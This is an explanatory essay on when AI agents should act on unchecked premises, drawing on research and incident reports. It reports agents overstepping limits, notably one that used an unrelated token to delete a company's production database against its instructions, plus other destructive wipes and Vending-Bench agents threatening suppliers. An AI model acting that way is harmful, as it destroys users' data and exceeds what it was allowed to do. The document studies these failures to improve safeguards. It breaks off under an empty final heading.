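# When an AI agent should act on information it has not yet verified

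## What it means to act before checking

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling outside software, reading the results and choosing its next step. It often has to choose while relying on a fact that is unchecked or out of date. For example, an agent may have a shipping address in memory that the user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address since, and the record has a confidence score of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, it should go ahead, because checking again would be more trouble than using a wrong address. If it is about to send a valuable item, it should confirm the address first, and not ship if it can't.

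The example comes from *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The address, its age, its source and its score are the same in both cases, so any method that rates only the memory will treat both shipments alike and get one wrong. How much checking a fact needs depends on what the agent is about to do with it.

### Agents, tool calls and premises

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to do something such as read a file, send an email or issue a refund. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to such software, the model picks the tool and a separate server carries out the request. Once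 the server has sent an email, the model can't unsend it. Many calls don't carry this risk. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated environments with a total of 541 tools, of which 365 only read or validate data and 176 change something.

A premise is a fact that must hold for a planned action to be right. The shipment depends on several premises, including that the address is current, that the box holds the item the user meant, and that the user has agreed to the cost. A search of the agent's memory will also return related information that is not a premise, such as the user's earlier orders. Wang and colleagues would not check this information, because they would check a memory only if an error in it would materially change the loss from carrying out the action.

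Verification means checking a premise or an output against a source other than the agent's own belief. Researchers use the word loosely, and *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) lists self-critique, confidence estimation and formal proof among its uses. The paper's own definition requires a verdict from a component separate from the one that produced the output, and a controller that makes the agent act on that verdict. Only the separate component is essential to verification, since the controller's role is enforcement.

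By that standard, the score of 0.72 does not verify anything. Wang and colleagues tested how unreliable such scores can be in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. They built a gate, which is software that allows a tool call, blocks it or requires a check first. When the gate used raw confidence scores, it required no checks and allowed a harmful action in 65.83% of cases. The researchers then recalibrated the scores on training cases in which they knew which memories were wrong. With the new scores, the gate blocked every harmful action or required a check first, and it still allowed every safe one.

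A provisional action is one the agent takes before verifying its premises, with a plan for what happens if those premises prove false. Sending the printed documents qualifies if the sender can print them again. Liu and colleagues describe some agents that acted without such a plan when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. These agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat, and left the traveller with no booking. Checking seat availability before cancelling would have exposed the problem.

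### Four states of information

| State | Meaning | The shipping address |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A source other than the agent's own belief has confirmed the premise | The user confirms it just before dispatch |
| Unverified | Nobody has checked the premise yet | The agent inferred it from an email signature |
| Stale | The premise was true when the agent read it but may have changed since | The user supplied it sixty days ago |
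| Refuted | A check has found the premise false | The user replies that they have moved |

"Unverified" describes the agent's evidence and leaves the truth of the matter open. An address from an email signature may well be correct.

Whether a result is stale usually depends on its age. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* page, a server attaches a lifetime in milliseconds to certain results. A list of tools with a lifetime of 300,000 counts as fresh for five minutes and as stale after that. The lifetime is only a hint, because the server may change the underlying data sooner. The receiving software may also use a stale result if it fails to fetch a new one. Since a result can be wrong while fresh or still right once stale, the label is mainly useful for deciding when to check again.

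When a premise is refuted, an agent should drop the plan that rested on it and make another, but it may fail to do so even if it recognizes that the premise is outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly overturned something in an assistant's memory. Models that recognized a memory as outdated did not always apply the updated belief, and models tended to go along with questions that presupposed the old fact. Even with the new evidence available, the best model reached only 55.2% accuracy, according to Wang and colleagues. An agent therefore needs a way to stop a plan when its premise fails, as well as a way to record the failure.

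A verified premise can still be false. The source used to check it may be wrong. In some of Wang and colleagues' test cases, the simulated checks were reliable only 70% or 90% of the time. The facts may also change after the check.

### Facts, other models' work and the user's wishes

An outside source can settle whether the user still lives at the address, because that is a fact about the world. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call such a missing fact a verification gap and recommend one limited check, after which the agent either continues or hands the matter to a person. The same gap can open after an action, for example when a web page does not show whether a payment went through.

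Knowing the facts is different from knowing what the user wants. A payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" needs to know which Sarah, how much and for what reason. It could look up every Sarah on the payroll and still not know which one the user meant. If it fills in a default, it makes the decision for the user. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this missing information a specification gap, and they recommend asking a question that names exactly the missing fields. Anthropic similarly distinguishes gaps an agent can research for itself from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. An agent may also know both the facts and what the user wants but still lack approval for this particular payment, which checking more facts cannot provide.

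Another model's output is harder to classify as verified or unverified, because it often looks like a fact. Suppose one agent passes another a note reading "address confirmed". The receiving agent cannot tell from the note whether the address is right, or whether the first agent checked anything. If it asks the first agent again, it gets the same belief a second time. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how such gaps compound within a single task when an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, later steps build on it, and no log records that it was an assumption. When several agents share the work, the assumption also passes between them, and the receiving agent is even less likely to spot it.

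### Why no fixed rule works

Acting, checking, waiting and declining each have drawbacks that an agent must weigh against one another. If it acts on false information, it may give a valuable item to a stranger. Checking uses money, computation or somebody's attention. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so needless questions make later answers less reliable. Waiting can do harm even when the check is free, because the courier may leave, the price may change, and information that was current at the start may go out of date. Declining a legitimate request harms the user by leaving it undone.

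A rule of always checking before acting has problems even apart from its cost. Some premises have no available check, so the agent could never act on them. Every check also relies on premises of its own, such as that the customer database is current, and an agent following the rule strictly would have to check those too, without end. An agent that always proceeds without checking avoids this regress, but it accepts every resulting error, including those nobody can repair.

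When Wang and colleagues tested both rules in ToolSandbox, always proceeding led to a harmful action in 66.67% of cases, and checking everything cut that to 23.67%. They had planted hidden changes in most of the test cases, so these rates do not show how often real memories are wrong. Much harm remained because the always-check rule used whichever acceptable check took the fewest resources, then went ahead without accounting for how much was still at stake. Even so, it raised the share of tasks completed from 68.23% to 74.58%.

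In AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, checking had the opposite effect on completed tasks. An agent that always proceeded finished 35.5% of tasks, while one that always checked finished 11.0%, because it let an action through in only about 37% of cases. Checking did reduce harm, from 19.5% of runs to 8.5%. The exact figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, but the gap in completed tasks is large.

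Liu and colleagues designed their test so that an agent could not pass by always acting or always refusing. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but in the other a single changed detail means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right, so either rule scores zero, and acting at random cannot be expected to beat 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, got 59.5% of the pairs right, though stronger models have come out since.

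Most scoring doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a checked answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of AgentBench, a widely used set of agent tests that scores database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that looked it up, so developers who tune their agents on such scores are rewarding guesses.

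### Transaction, commit and rollback

Databases have long been able to do work first and decide afterwards whether to keep it. They do this with transactions, which are groups of steps that take effect together or not at all. *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual for the PostgreSQL database, uses the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob. The bank's database has to subtract $100 from Alice's balance and her branch's total, then add it to Bob's balance and his branch's total. Without a transaction, $100 would vanish if the system crashed after the two subtractions.

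To prevent this, the programmer marks where the group begins, and the database treats every change after that point as provisional and hides it from other programs. A report that adds up the branch totals during this time will use the old figures throughout. When all four changes are in place, the program issues a commit, which makes them final and visible to others. If the program detects partway through that Alice's balance has gone negative, it issues a rollback instead, and the database discards the changes and returns to the earlier state. The program can also set a savepoint after debiting Alice, so that if the money should have gone to Wally, it can undo the credit to Bob and keep the debit.

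In this example, the program took the money out of Alice's account before it knew whether she had enough. That did no harm, because nobody could see the withdrawal or build on it before the commit. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) observed that a program can abandon a transaction whenever its input data look bad, and that this requires nothing extra because the machinery for undoing work already exists.

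The protection covers only changes to the database. Gray used the term "real actions" for those that nobody can undo, and gave cash dispensers as an example. A rollback can restore the balance in Bob's account but cannot recover the cash he has taken. After a commit, too, the only remedy is another transaction that offsets the first, as when an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference.

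Much of what agents do cannot be fully undone. Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compares them on the blog Computer Architecture Today with processors, which also run ahead on a guess and discard the work if the guess was wrong. A processor's instruction set defines which results count as final, so the programmer never sees the discarded work. Agents have no equivalent definition, and one that backs out of a mistake may leave behind stale files, running processes and requests that other companies' servers have already received.

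### The order of decisions

Before an agent changes something outside itself, it identifies the premises the action depends on, the state of each premise, and who or what could settle it. It then weighs the four downsides and decides whether to proceed, check first or decline. That choice depends largely on whether anyone could undo the action or at least offset it. If the agent proceeds while a check is still running, it must separate the work it can safely do in the meantime from the effects it must hold back until the check finishes. It must also label anything it passes to other agents before then as unverified. If the premise proves false, someone has to trace and correct everything that depended on it, which is possible only if the agent kept a record as it worked.

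## How agents fail when they act too early

In three publicly reported incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents destroyed a user's data after acting on a false assumption that a single lookup could have corrected. Researchers have found similar errors in simulated businesses, databases and conversations, where every step the agent takes is recorded. Most of these failures fall into four kinds, and one run can contain several.

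| Kind of failure | What the agent takes for granted | A check that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed scope | The action will affect only what the agent intends | Look up what the target is and what else uses it |
| Assumed success | The previous step worked | Read the result back before the next step |
| Stale memory | What was true earlier still holds | Compare the memory with later information, or ask |
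| Early fixation | The first reading of the situation is right | Look for evidence that fits a different reading |

### Assumed scope

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion command. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know it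 could also delete data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume and had not read Railway's documentation. Looking up the volume's ID would have shown that the guess was wrong, and reading the documentation would have shown that the deletion was permanent. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee quoted the relevant line: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." Volumes deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but that protection did not cover commands sent by software.

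The deletion would have been unjustified even if the agent had guessed correctly about the volume, because Crane had not asked it to delete anything and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.

Crane believed that the recent backups had gone with the volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026). The backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. The recovery came two days after the loss, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Railway now holds deletions sent by software for 48 hours as well.

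Crane and Railway agree on which command the agent ran and what it deleted. The evidence for the agent's reasoning is weaker because it comes from what the agent wrote afterwards. A model can write a plausible explanation for an action even when something else led to it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026) advised caution for this reason. The agent plainly acted without checking, but the claim that it "guessed" about the test environment comes only from its own later account.

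In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the production database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in Russian. The developer had connected the agent to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command needs a "shadow database", a disposable database in which the tool can rebuild the structure from scratch. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead.

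Prisma, the company behind the tool, explains on its blog that the command wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. It also warns users in its documentation not to give the same address for the shadow database and the real one. Comparing the two addresses would have prevented the loss, whether the agent had mistaken the live database for a disposable one or did not know that the command wipes anything.

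The developer found the tables empty about ten minutes into the session. The wipe affected all 22, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from outdated instructions that omitted two tables, so those two disappeared. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the *Prisma* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The database lists the model's role as alleged, and the published accounts go back to the developer's own post.

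Agents also guess about their surroundings when a wrong guess destroys nothing. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of agents working with files, spreadsheets and databases. Three models, IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each attempted ten tasks 30 times. Roig identified four types of failure, including premature action without grounding. Typically, an agent guessed the names of tables or columns instead of using its tools to read them. All three models did this, but DeepSeek V3.1 did it much less often than Granite 4 Small.

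In one task the agent had to count the customers in a spreadsheet and calculate their average age. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, and in 21 of those it started with a wrong guess, such as a column named "age" when the real name was "AGE_YRS". Its code ran despite the missing column and produced an average of 0.0. After reading this output, the model treated the zero average as an error, looked up the real column names and corrected the code. With four spreadsheets and six questions, it succeeded in only 2 of 30 attempts. In 14 of the 28 failures it got stuck repeating text endlessly, and wrong guesses were not the main reason for the low success rate.

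A guessed value can be harder to notice than a guessed name. If an agent filters orders by a region code that does not exist, the database may return a plausible answer and no error. Such guesses were the most common cause of Llama 4 Maverick's 17 failures on six database questions. In other attempts, the model found that a requested company was not in the database, then substituted one with a similar name.

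Roig concludes that the ability to recover from errors predicts success better than getting the first step right. That holds for tasks where the agent can see a wrong average and recalculate it. PocketOS's agent could not undo its first attempt, so skill at recovery would not have helped it.

### Assumed success of the last step

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, and attempts to restore them reportedly failed. This kind of loss can happen because a move command may treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file, so each file replaces the one before it. Listing the directory after the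 first command would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

The AI Incident Database links to what Gupta presented as a record of the full session. The specific cause is less certain. The technology news site Slashdot quoted a message in which the agent wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently".

Roig's tasks included a harmless version of the same situation, in which agents had to create two files in a folder that did not exist. An agent that wrongly assumed the folder was there would get an error message and could create the folder. Llama 4 Maverick completed this task in all 30 attempts. An agent that moves on without checking depends on its tools to report failure, and Gupta's agent either received no such report or missed it.

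An agent can act too early when its last step has worked but the result has not yet arrived. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and instructed a second agent to load the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,217.93, against $844.05 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

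Several of the worst runs began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the main agent treated the goods as delivered, though they might not arrive until later in the day. A second agent then tried to load the machine, found nothing in the storeroom and reported an error. The main agent could have checked the inventory again that afternoon or waited for the email announcing that the goods had arrived.

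The agents kept the false premise and looked for another explanation of the error. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the model wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. OpenAI's o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the supposed problem, and later stopped formatting its tool calls correctly for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and wrote that it was almost out of money, although it still had about half its starting balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action.

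Trying to load the machine too early did almost no harm by itself. The error report showed that the stock had not yet arrived. One run with Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered hundreds of messages later, when the model noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to load the machine. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Stale memory

An agent's memory can become wrong without anybody contradicting it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't mention the commute, but an assistant planning the user's week should no longer suggest cycling. The scenarios in *STALE* all have this form. In some, the new information is about the same fact as the old, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In others, as with the broken leg, it is about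 a different fact that affects the old one.

The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to a total of 150,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They tested each scenario with three prompts. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second was a request that presupposed it did, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was a neutral request, such as one for a commuting plan, that the model could answer well only by using the new information. The scores below are averages over both types of scenario.

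| System | Asked directly | Question presupposes the old fact | Neutral request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted an outdated fact in nearly four out of five cases where the user assumed it was still true. This matters for agents because instructions often contain such assumptions. For example, a user who writes "send it to my Seattle address" assumes they still live there and doesn't prompt the agent to check.

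Better search would not be enough to fix the problem. The researchers found that LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a model, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but ranked the old information first in 88.2% of them. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the matching old memory among its three closest results in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Both versions stayed in memory, so the model had to choose between them each time.

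When new information arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, marks each affected memory as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown, and blocks the use of outdated ones as premises. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On neutral requests, however, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem scored 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without such a system.

STALE measures what models write in reply to a question, and none of its scenarios ends in a payment or a deletion. Another model graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human judges 95.8% of the time.

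### Early fixation on one reading

An agent can also settle on an interpretation early and fit everything that follows into it. In one *Vending-Bench* run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold little because it had not understood how to stock the machine. It blamed the location and began looking into permits for a new one. In one of Roig's records, Llama 4 Maverick was trying to find out why its code had not created some folders. It asked for the current directory, received the path of an unrelated one, and from then on tried to create the folders there, although the correct path had been in its instructions from the start.

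People found these examples by reading transcripts and judging where a run went wrong. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs inside the model that it had settled. They had Llama-3.1-70B research 100 questions with a search tool, ten times each. At every step they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its processing at that point. For each pair of runs on the same question, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, which approaches 1 as they point in the same direction. A high average meant that the runs had reached a similar internal state.

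The number of steps varied less from run to run for questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step (correlation −0.35). Mehta and Datta found the same pattern in two other models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium-14B, and a stronger correlation (−0.83) when they gave Llama a different set of questions.

Much of this arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and the hidden states added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for text similarity. The link was also absent on the harder half of the original questions.

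The measure cannot distinguish a sound early conclusion from a premature one. On 21 of the 94 questions in the main analysis, the runs mostly agreed on an answer but were almost always wrong. The runs' hidden states were about as similar to each other on these questions as on the ones the model usually got right. Telling the model at the third step to commit to a strategy did not make its answers more accurate. Researchers can therefore recognize early fixation in a transcript once they know the right answer, but they cannot yet detect it reliably while the agent is working.

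The same result suggests that running an agent several times and trusting the answer if the runs agree is an easy but unreliable substitute for verification. Agreement shows that the model's behaviour is stable, but the runs can all agree on a wrong answer.

### Newer models and the question of frequency

Most of the models in these experiments are old. *Vending-Bench* used models from 2024 and early 2025, Roig's three are from 2025, and Mehta and Datta's are older. STALE includes models from early 2026, but developers have released stronger ones since. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

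The incidents give some evidence that newer models still make these mistakes. Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database three months after Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted one, and in both cases the agent had not established what its command would affect. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* described how Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who recovered them through Dropbox. This case is weaker evidence than the other two because a deletion alone does not show that an unchecked assumption caused it.

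Running a simulated vending business is still hard for agents. In *AutoVend* (2026), five agents each managed 20 machines and a shared warehouse, and four did worse than a simple set of inventory rules. This does not show that current agents still count goods as delivered before they arrive, because the four may have chosen poor prices or products instead.

Neither the incident reports nor the benchmarks show how often agents fail this way in ordinary use. People post when an agent destroys a database, but hardly anyone posts when one guesses and happens to be right. Without a count of those correct guesses, three incidents could reflect a common failure or a very rare one. Benchmarks count every attempt, but the errors in their scenarios are planted, as in the ToolSandbox tests and in STALE, where every scenario contains an outdated memory.

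## Deciding whether to proceed, check first or decline

A single lookup would have prevented most of the failures above, but an agent that looks everything up finishes few tasks and still does some harm. It needs to know which checks are worth running. Doctors have a similar problem when a patient might have a disease and the treatment has side effects. In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is justified, and their reasoning carries over to agents.

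The reasoning applies only to actions the user has permitted, which rules out deletions like the one at PocketOS.

### The action threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. There are four possible outcomes, since the patient is either sick or healthy and the doctor either treats or doesn't. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when

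p > H / (H + B).

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a treatment whose benefit is nine times as large as its harm, which puts the threshold for treating at a 10% probability of disease. The doctor should therefore treat many patients who are probably healthy. Out of ten patients at the threshold, one gains 9 and the other nine lose 1 each, so treating them all breaks even.

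For an agent, p is the probability that the premise is true, which here means that the address is right. If delivering the printed documents has a benefit of 9 and sending them to the wrong address causes a harm of 1, the agent should send them whenever p is above 10%. If the package holds something whose loss would cause a harm of 91, and the benefit is still 9, the threshold rises to 91%. An agent whose memory of the address has a 72% chance of being right can therefore rely on it to send the documents but not the valuable item.

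Doctors' thresholds for treatment shift in the same way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African survey in which doctors decided what to do for hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. Their answers implied that they would treat an unstable hospital patient at a 3.4% probability of tuberculosis, but a stable one only at 79.6%, because a missed diagnosis is more dangerous for a patient who is already very ill.

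### Adding a check

The 1975 rule assumes that no further test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test, which replaced the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. If it is between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

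Both thresholds can be calculated from the benefit, the harm and the accuracy of the test. Suppose the benefit is 9, the harm is 1 and the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. The formulas from de Rooij and colleagues then put the thresholds at 1.2% and 50%. At 1.2%, a positive result raises the probability of disease to 10%, the original threshold, so below 1.2% even a positive result would not justify treatment. At 50%, a negative result lowers the probability to 10%, so above 50% the doctor would treat whatever the test found.

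These limits leave out the burden of the test itself, whether in money, delay or risk to the patient. If that burden is 0.3 on the same scale, testing is worthwhile only between about 5% and 33%. If it is 0.72 or more, testing is never worthwhile.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* put the general principle into mathematical form. One of his examples was a construction company that would like to know its rivals' lowest bid before submitting its own. The information is worth the extra profit the company can expect from learning that bid first. If the company would submit the same bid whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing.

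A check is worthwhile for an agent only if at least one possible result would change what the agent does, and even then the improvement may be too small to justify the check. According to lecture notes from *ECE 307*, an engineering course at the University of Illinois, no check can be worth more than perfect information. An agent can therefore rule out any check that needs more resources than perfect information would justify, even without knowing how reliable the check is.

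### Why a check cannot make a fixed action safer

Wang and colleagues prove that scoring a check by how much it lowers the risk of the planned action can never give a positive score.

Suppose an agent has 100 packages to send, and 20 of the addresses are wrong. Each package sent to a wrong address costs 100. A checker is right 90% of the time, so it confirms 72 of the 80 correct addresses and flags the other 8. It flags 18 of the 20 wrong addresses and confirms the other 2.

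If the agent ships every package regardless of the result, 20 go astray, the same number as without the checker. The agent now knows that the flagged packages are riskier and the confirmed ones safer, but the average loss is still 20 per package. Subtracting the cost of the check makes the score negative, so an agent that checks only when the score is positive will never check anything.

The check becomes useful once a flag can stop a shipment. Suppose each check costs 1 and each package held back costs 10. Over 100 packages, the agent loses 200 on the two wrong addresses it ships to, 260 on the 26 packages it holds back and 100 on the checks. That averages 5.6 per package, compared with 20 for shipping everything and 10 for holding everything back.

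### How the right choice changes with the stakes

Wang and colleagues proved that as the consequences of an error get worse and everything else stays the same, an agent's best choice can change from proceeding to checking first, and then to declining without checking.

In the shipping example, each address has a 0.2 probability of being wrong, the checker is 90% reliable, a check costs 1 and declining costs 10. If an error costs θ, the average costs are:

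- proceeding: 0.2θ
- checking and following the result: 1 + (0.26 × 10) + 0.02θ, or 3.6 + 0.02θ
- declining: 10

Proceeding and checking are equally good when θ, the loss from an error, is 20, and checking and declining are equally good when θ is 320. The agent should therefore proceed if θ is below 20, check first if it is between 20 and 320, and decline if it is above 320.

| Cost of an error | Proceed | Check and follow the result | Decline | Best choice |
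|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 10 | Check |
| 350 | 70.0 | 10.6 | 10 | Decline |

Once an error costs more than 320, the agent should decline without checking, because an address the checker has confirmed still has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. Above 370, that risk is worse than the cost of declining, so the agent would decline whatever the checker reported. Between 320 and 370, the agent would ship after a confirmation, but the expected gain from checking is less than the price of the check.

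The upper limit depends heavily on how reliable the checker is. The same calculation gives these ranges:

| Reliability of the checker | Proceed if an error costs less than | Decline if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34 | 87 |
| 90% | 20 | 320 |
| 99% | 15 | 3,470 |
| 100% | 15 | No limit |

A perfect checker removes the last range because a confirmation leaves no risk. Checking then costs 1, plus 10 in the one case in five where the address is wrong, for an average of 3 however expensive an error would be. The range disappears only if the check costs less than 8. With a perfect check, the agent avoids declining the 80% of shipments that are fine, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so at any higher price it would do better to decline without checking.

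The calculation also assumes that the agent has only one checker. Suppose an error costs 500 and the agent has a second checker that is equally reliable and errs independently of the first. If the agent ships only when both confirm the address, its average cost is 6.2, less than the cost of declining. An agent facing a high-stakes action should therefore look for an independent source before it declines. Declining can also mean passing the decision to a person who has such a source.

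### AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a gate called AMV-Guard. When an agent proposes an action that would change something, a language model, together with a set of rules about the tools, lists the action's premises. The gate then estimates how likely each relevant memory is to be wrong, calculates the value of each available check and runs the most valuable one. It updates its estimates after each result and stops when no remaining check is worth running.

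The gate then proceeds or declines. It can proceed only if it also estimates the probability of serious harm at 5% or less. If a check shows that a premise is almost certainly false, the gate returns the plan to the agent, which can propose a different action.

Sometimes two checks together would change the decision when neither would alone, so if no single check seems worthwhile, the gate searches for a useful pair. In tuning runs on ToolSandbox, it let through 100% of the safe actions with this feature and only 17.0% without it.

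The table compares AMV-Guard with the two fixed rules. Actions let through include those the agent proposed after revising its plan.

| Simulation and rule | Cases with a harmful action allowed | Cases with an action let through | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: always proceed | 66.67% | 100% | 68.23% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox: always check | 23.67% | 62.67% | 74.58% | 1.976 |
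| ToolSandbox: AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 73.91% | 1.219 |
| AppWorld: always proceed | 18.95% | 100% | 35.5% | 0 |
| AppWorld: always check | 6.32% | 37.37% | 11.0% | 5.600 |
| AppWorld: AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 57.37% | 28.0% | 2.090 |

A gate could prevent all harm by blocking every action, so the share of actions it allows matters as much as the harm. In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard allowed an action in fewer than half the cases, but only a third of the original proposals were safe, and it allowed all of those. In 31.83% of cases the agent finished without needing the action, and in 24.00% the gate declined. A simpler version that did not use each result to choose the next check also allowed no harmful actions, but it spent 1.843 on checks.

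The zero covers only errors the gate could catch. In 6.25% of runs, the agent had misunderstood the task or proposed the wrong action, which checking its memories could not fix. With those errors included, 7.03% of runs ended in harm.

AMV-Guard's results in AppWorld were weaker. It finished far more tasks than a policy of always checking but fewer than a policy of always proceeding, and it blocked about three in ten safe actions. The researchers moved only the decision rule to AppWorld, without the part that lists premises or chooses among several checks, so this did not test the whole system.

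The results also depended on the model. When the researchers ran the ToolSandbox test with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard again allowed no harmful actions and did little checking. But the agent completed only 70.16% of tasks, compared with 77.19% when it always proceeded and 79.84% when it always checked. The evidence that AMV-Guard reduces harmful actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps agents complete more tasks.

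### The cost of delay

When deciding whether to check, an agent should count what it loses by waiting. If the shipping check costs 1 and waiting for it costs another 3, checking is worthwhile only when an error costs between 37 and 170. If waiting cost nothing, the range would be 20 to 320. If waiting costs more than 5.4, the agent should never check, and should proceed if an error costs less than 50 and decline otherwise. Similarly, a doctor who suspects sepsis may have to treat the patient before the laboratory results arrive.

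How much harm a delay does depends on its timing. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where the loss grows steadily with time, from a deadline, where waiting causes little or no loss until a certain moment and then a large one. If a courier collects packages at 5:00 p.m., a ten-minute check at noon does almost no harm, but the same check at 4:55 could delay the package by a day. The agent therefore needs to know how long a check will take as well as its price. The best action may also have changed by the time the result arrives.

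Delay can also raise the action threshold. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that the threshold rises as the benefit of acting falls. In the medical example, if waiting reduces the benefit of treatment from 9 to 4, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. An agent that waits too long may therefore find that an action it could have justified earlier is no longer worth the risk, even though it has found no new evidence against it.

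### The value of keeping a choice open

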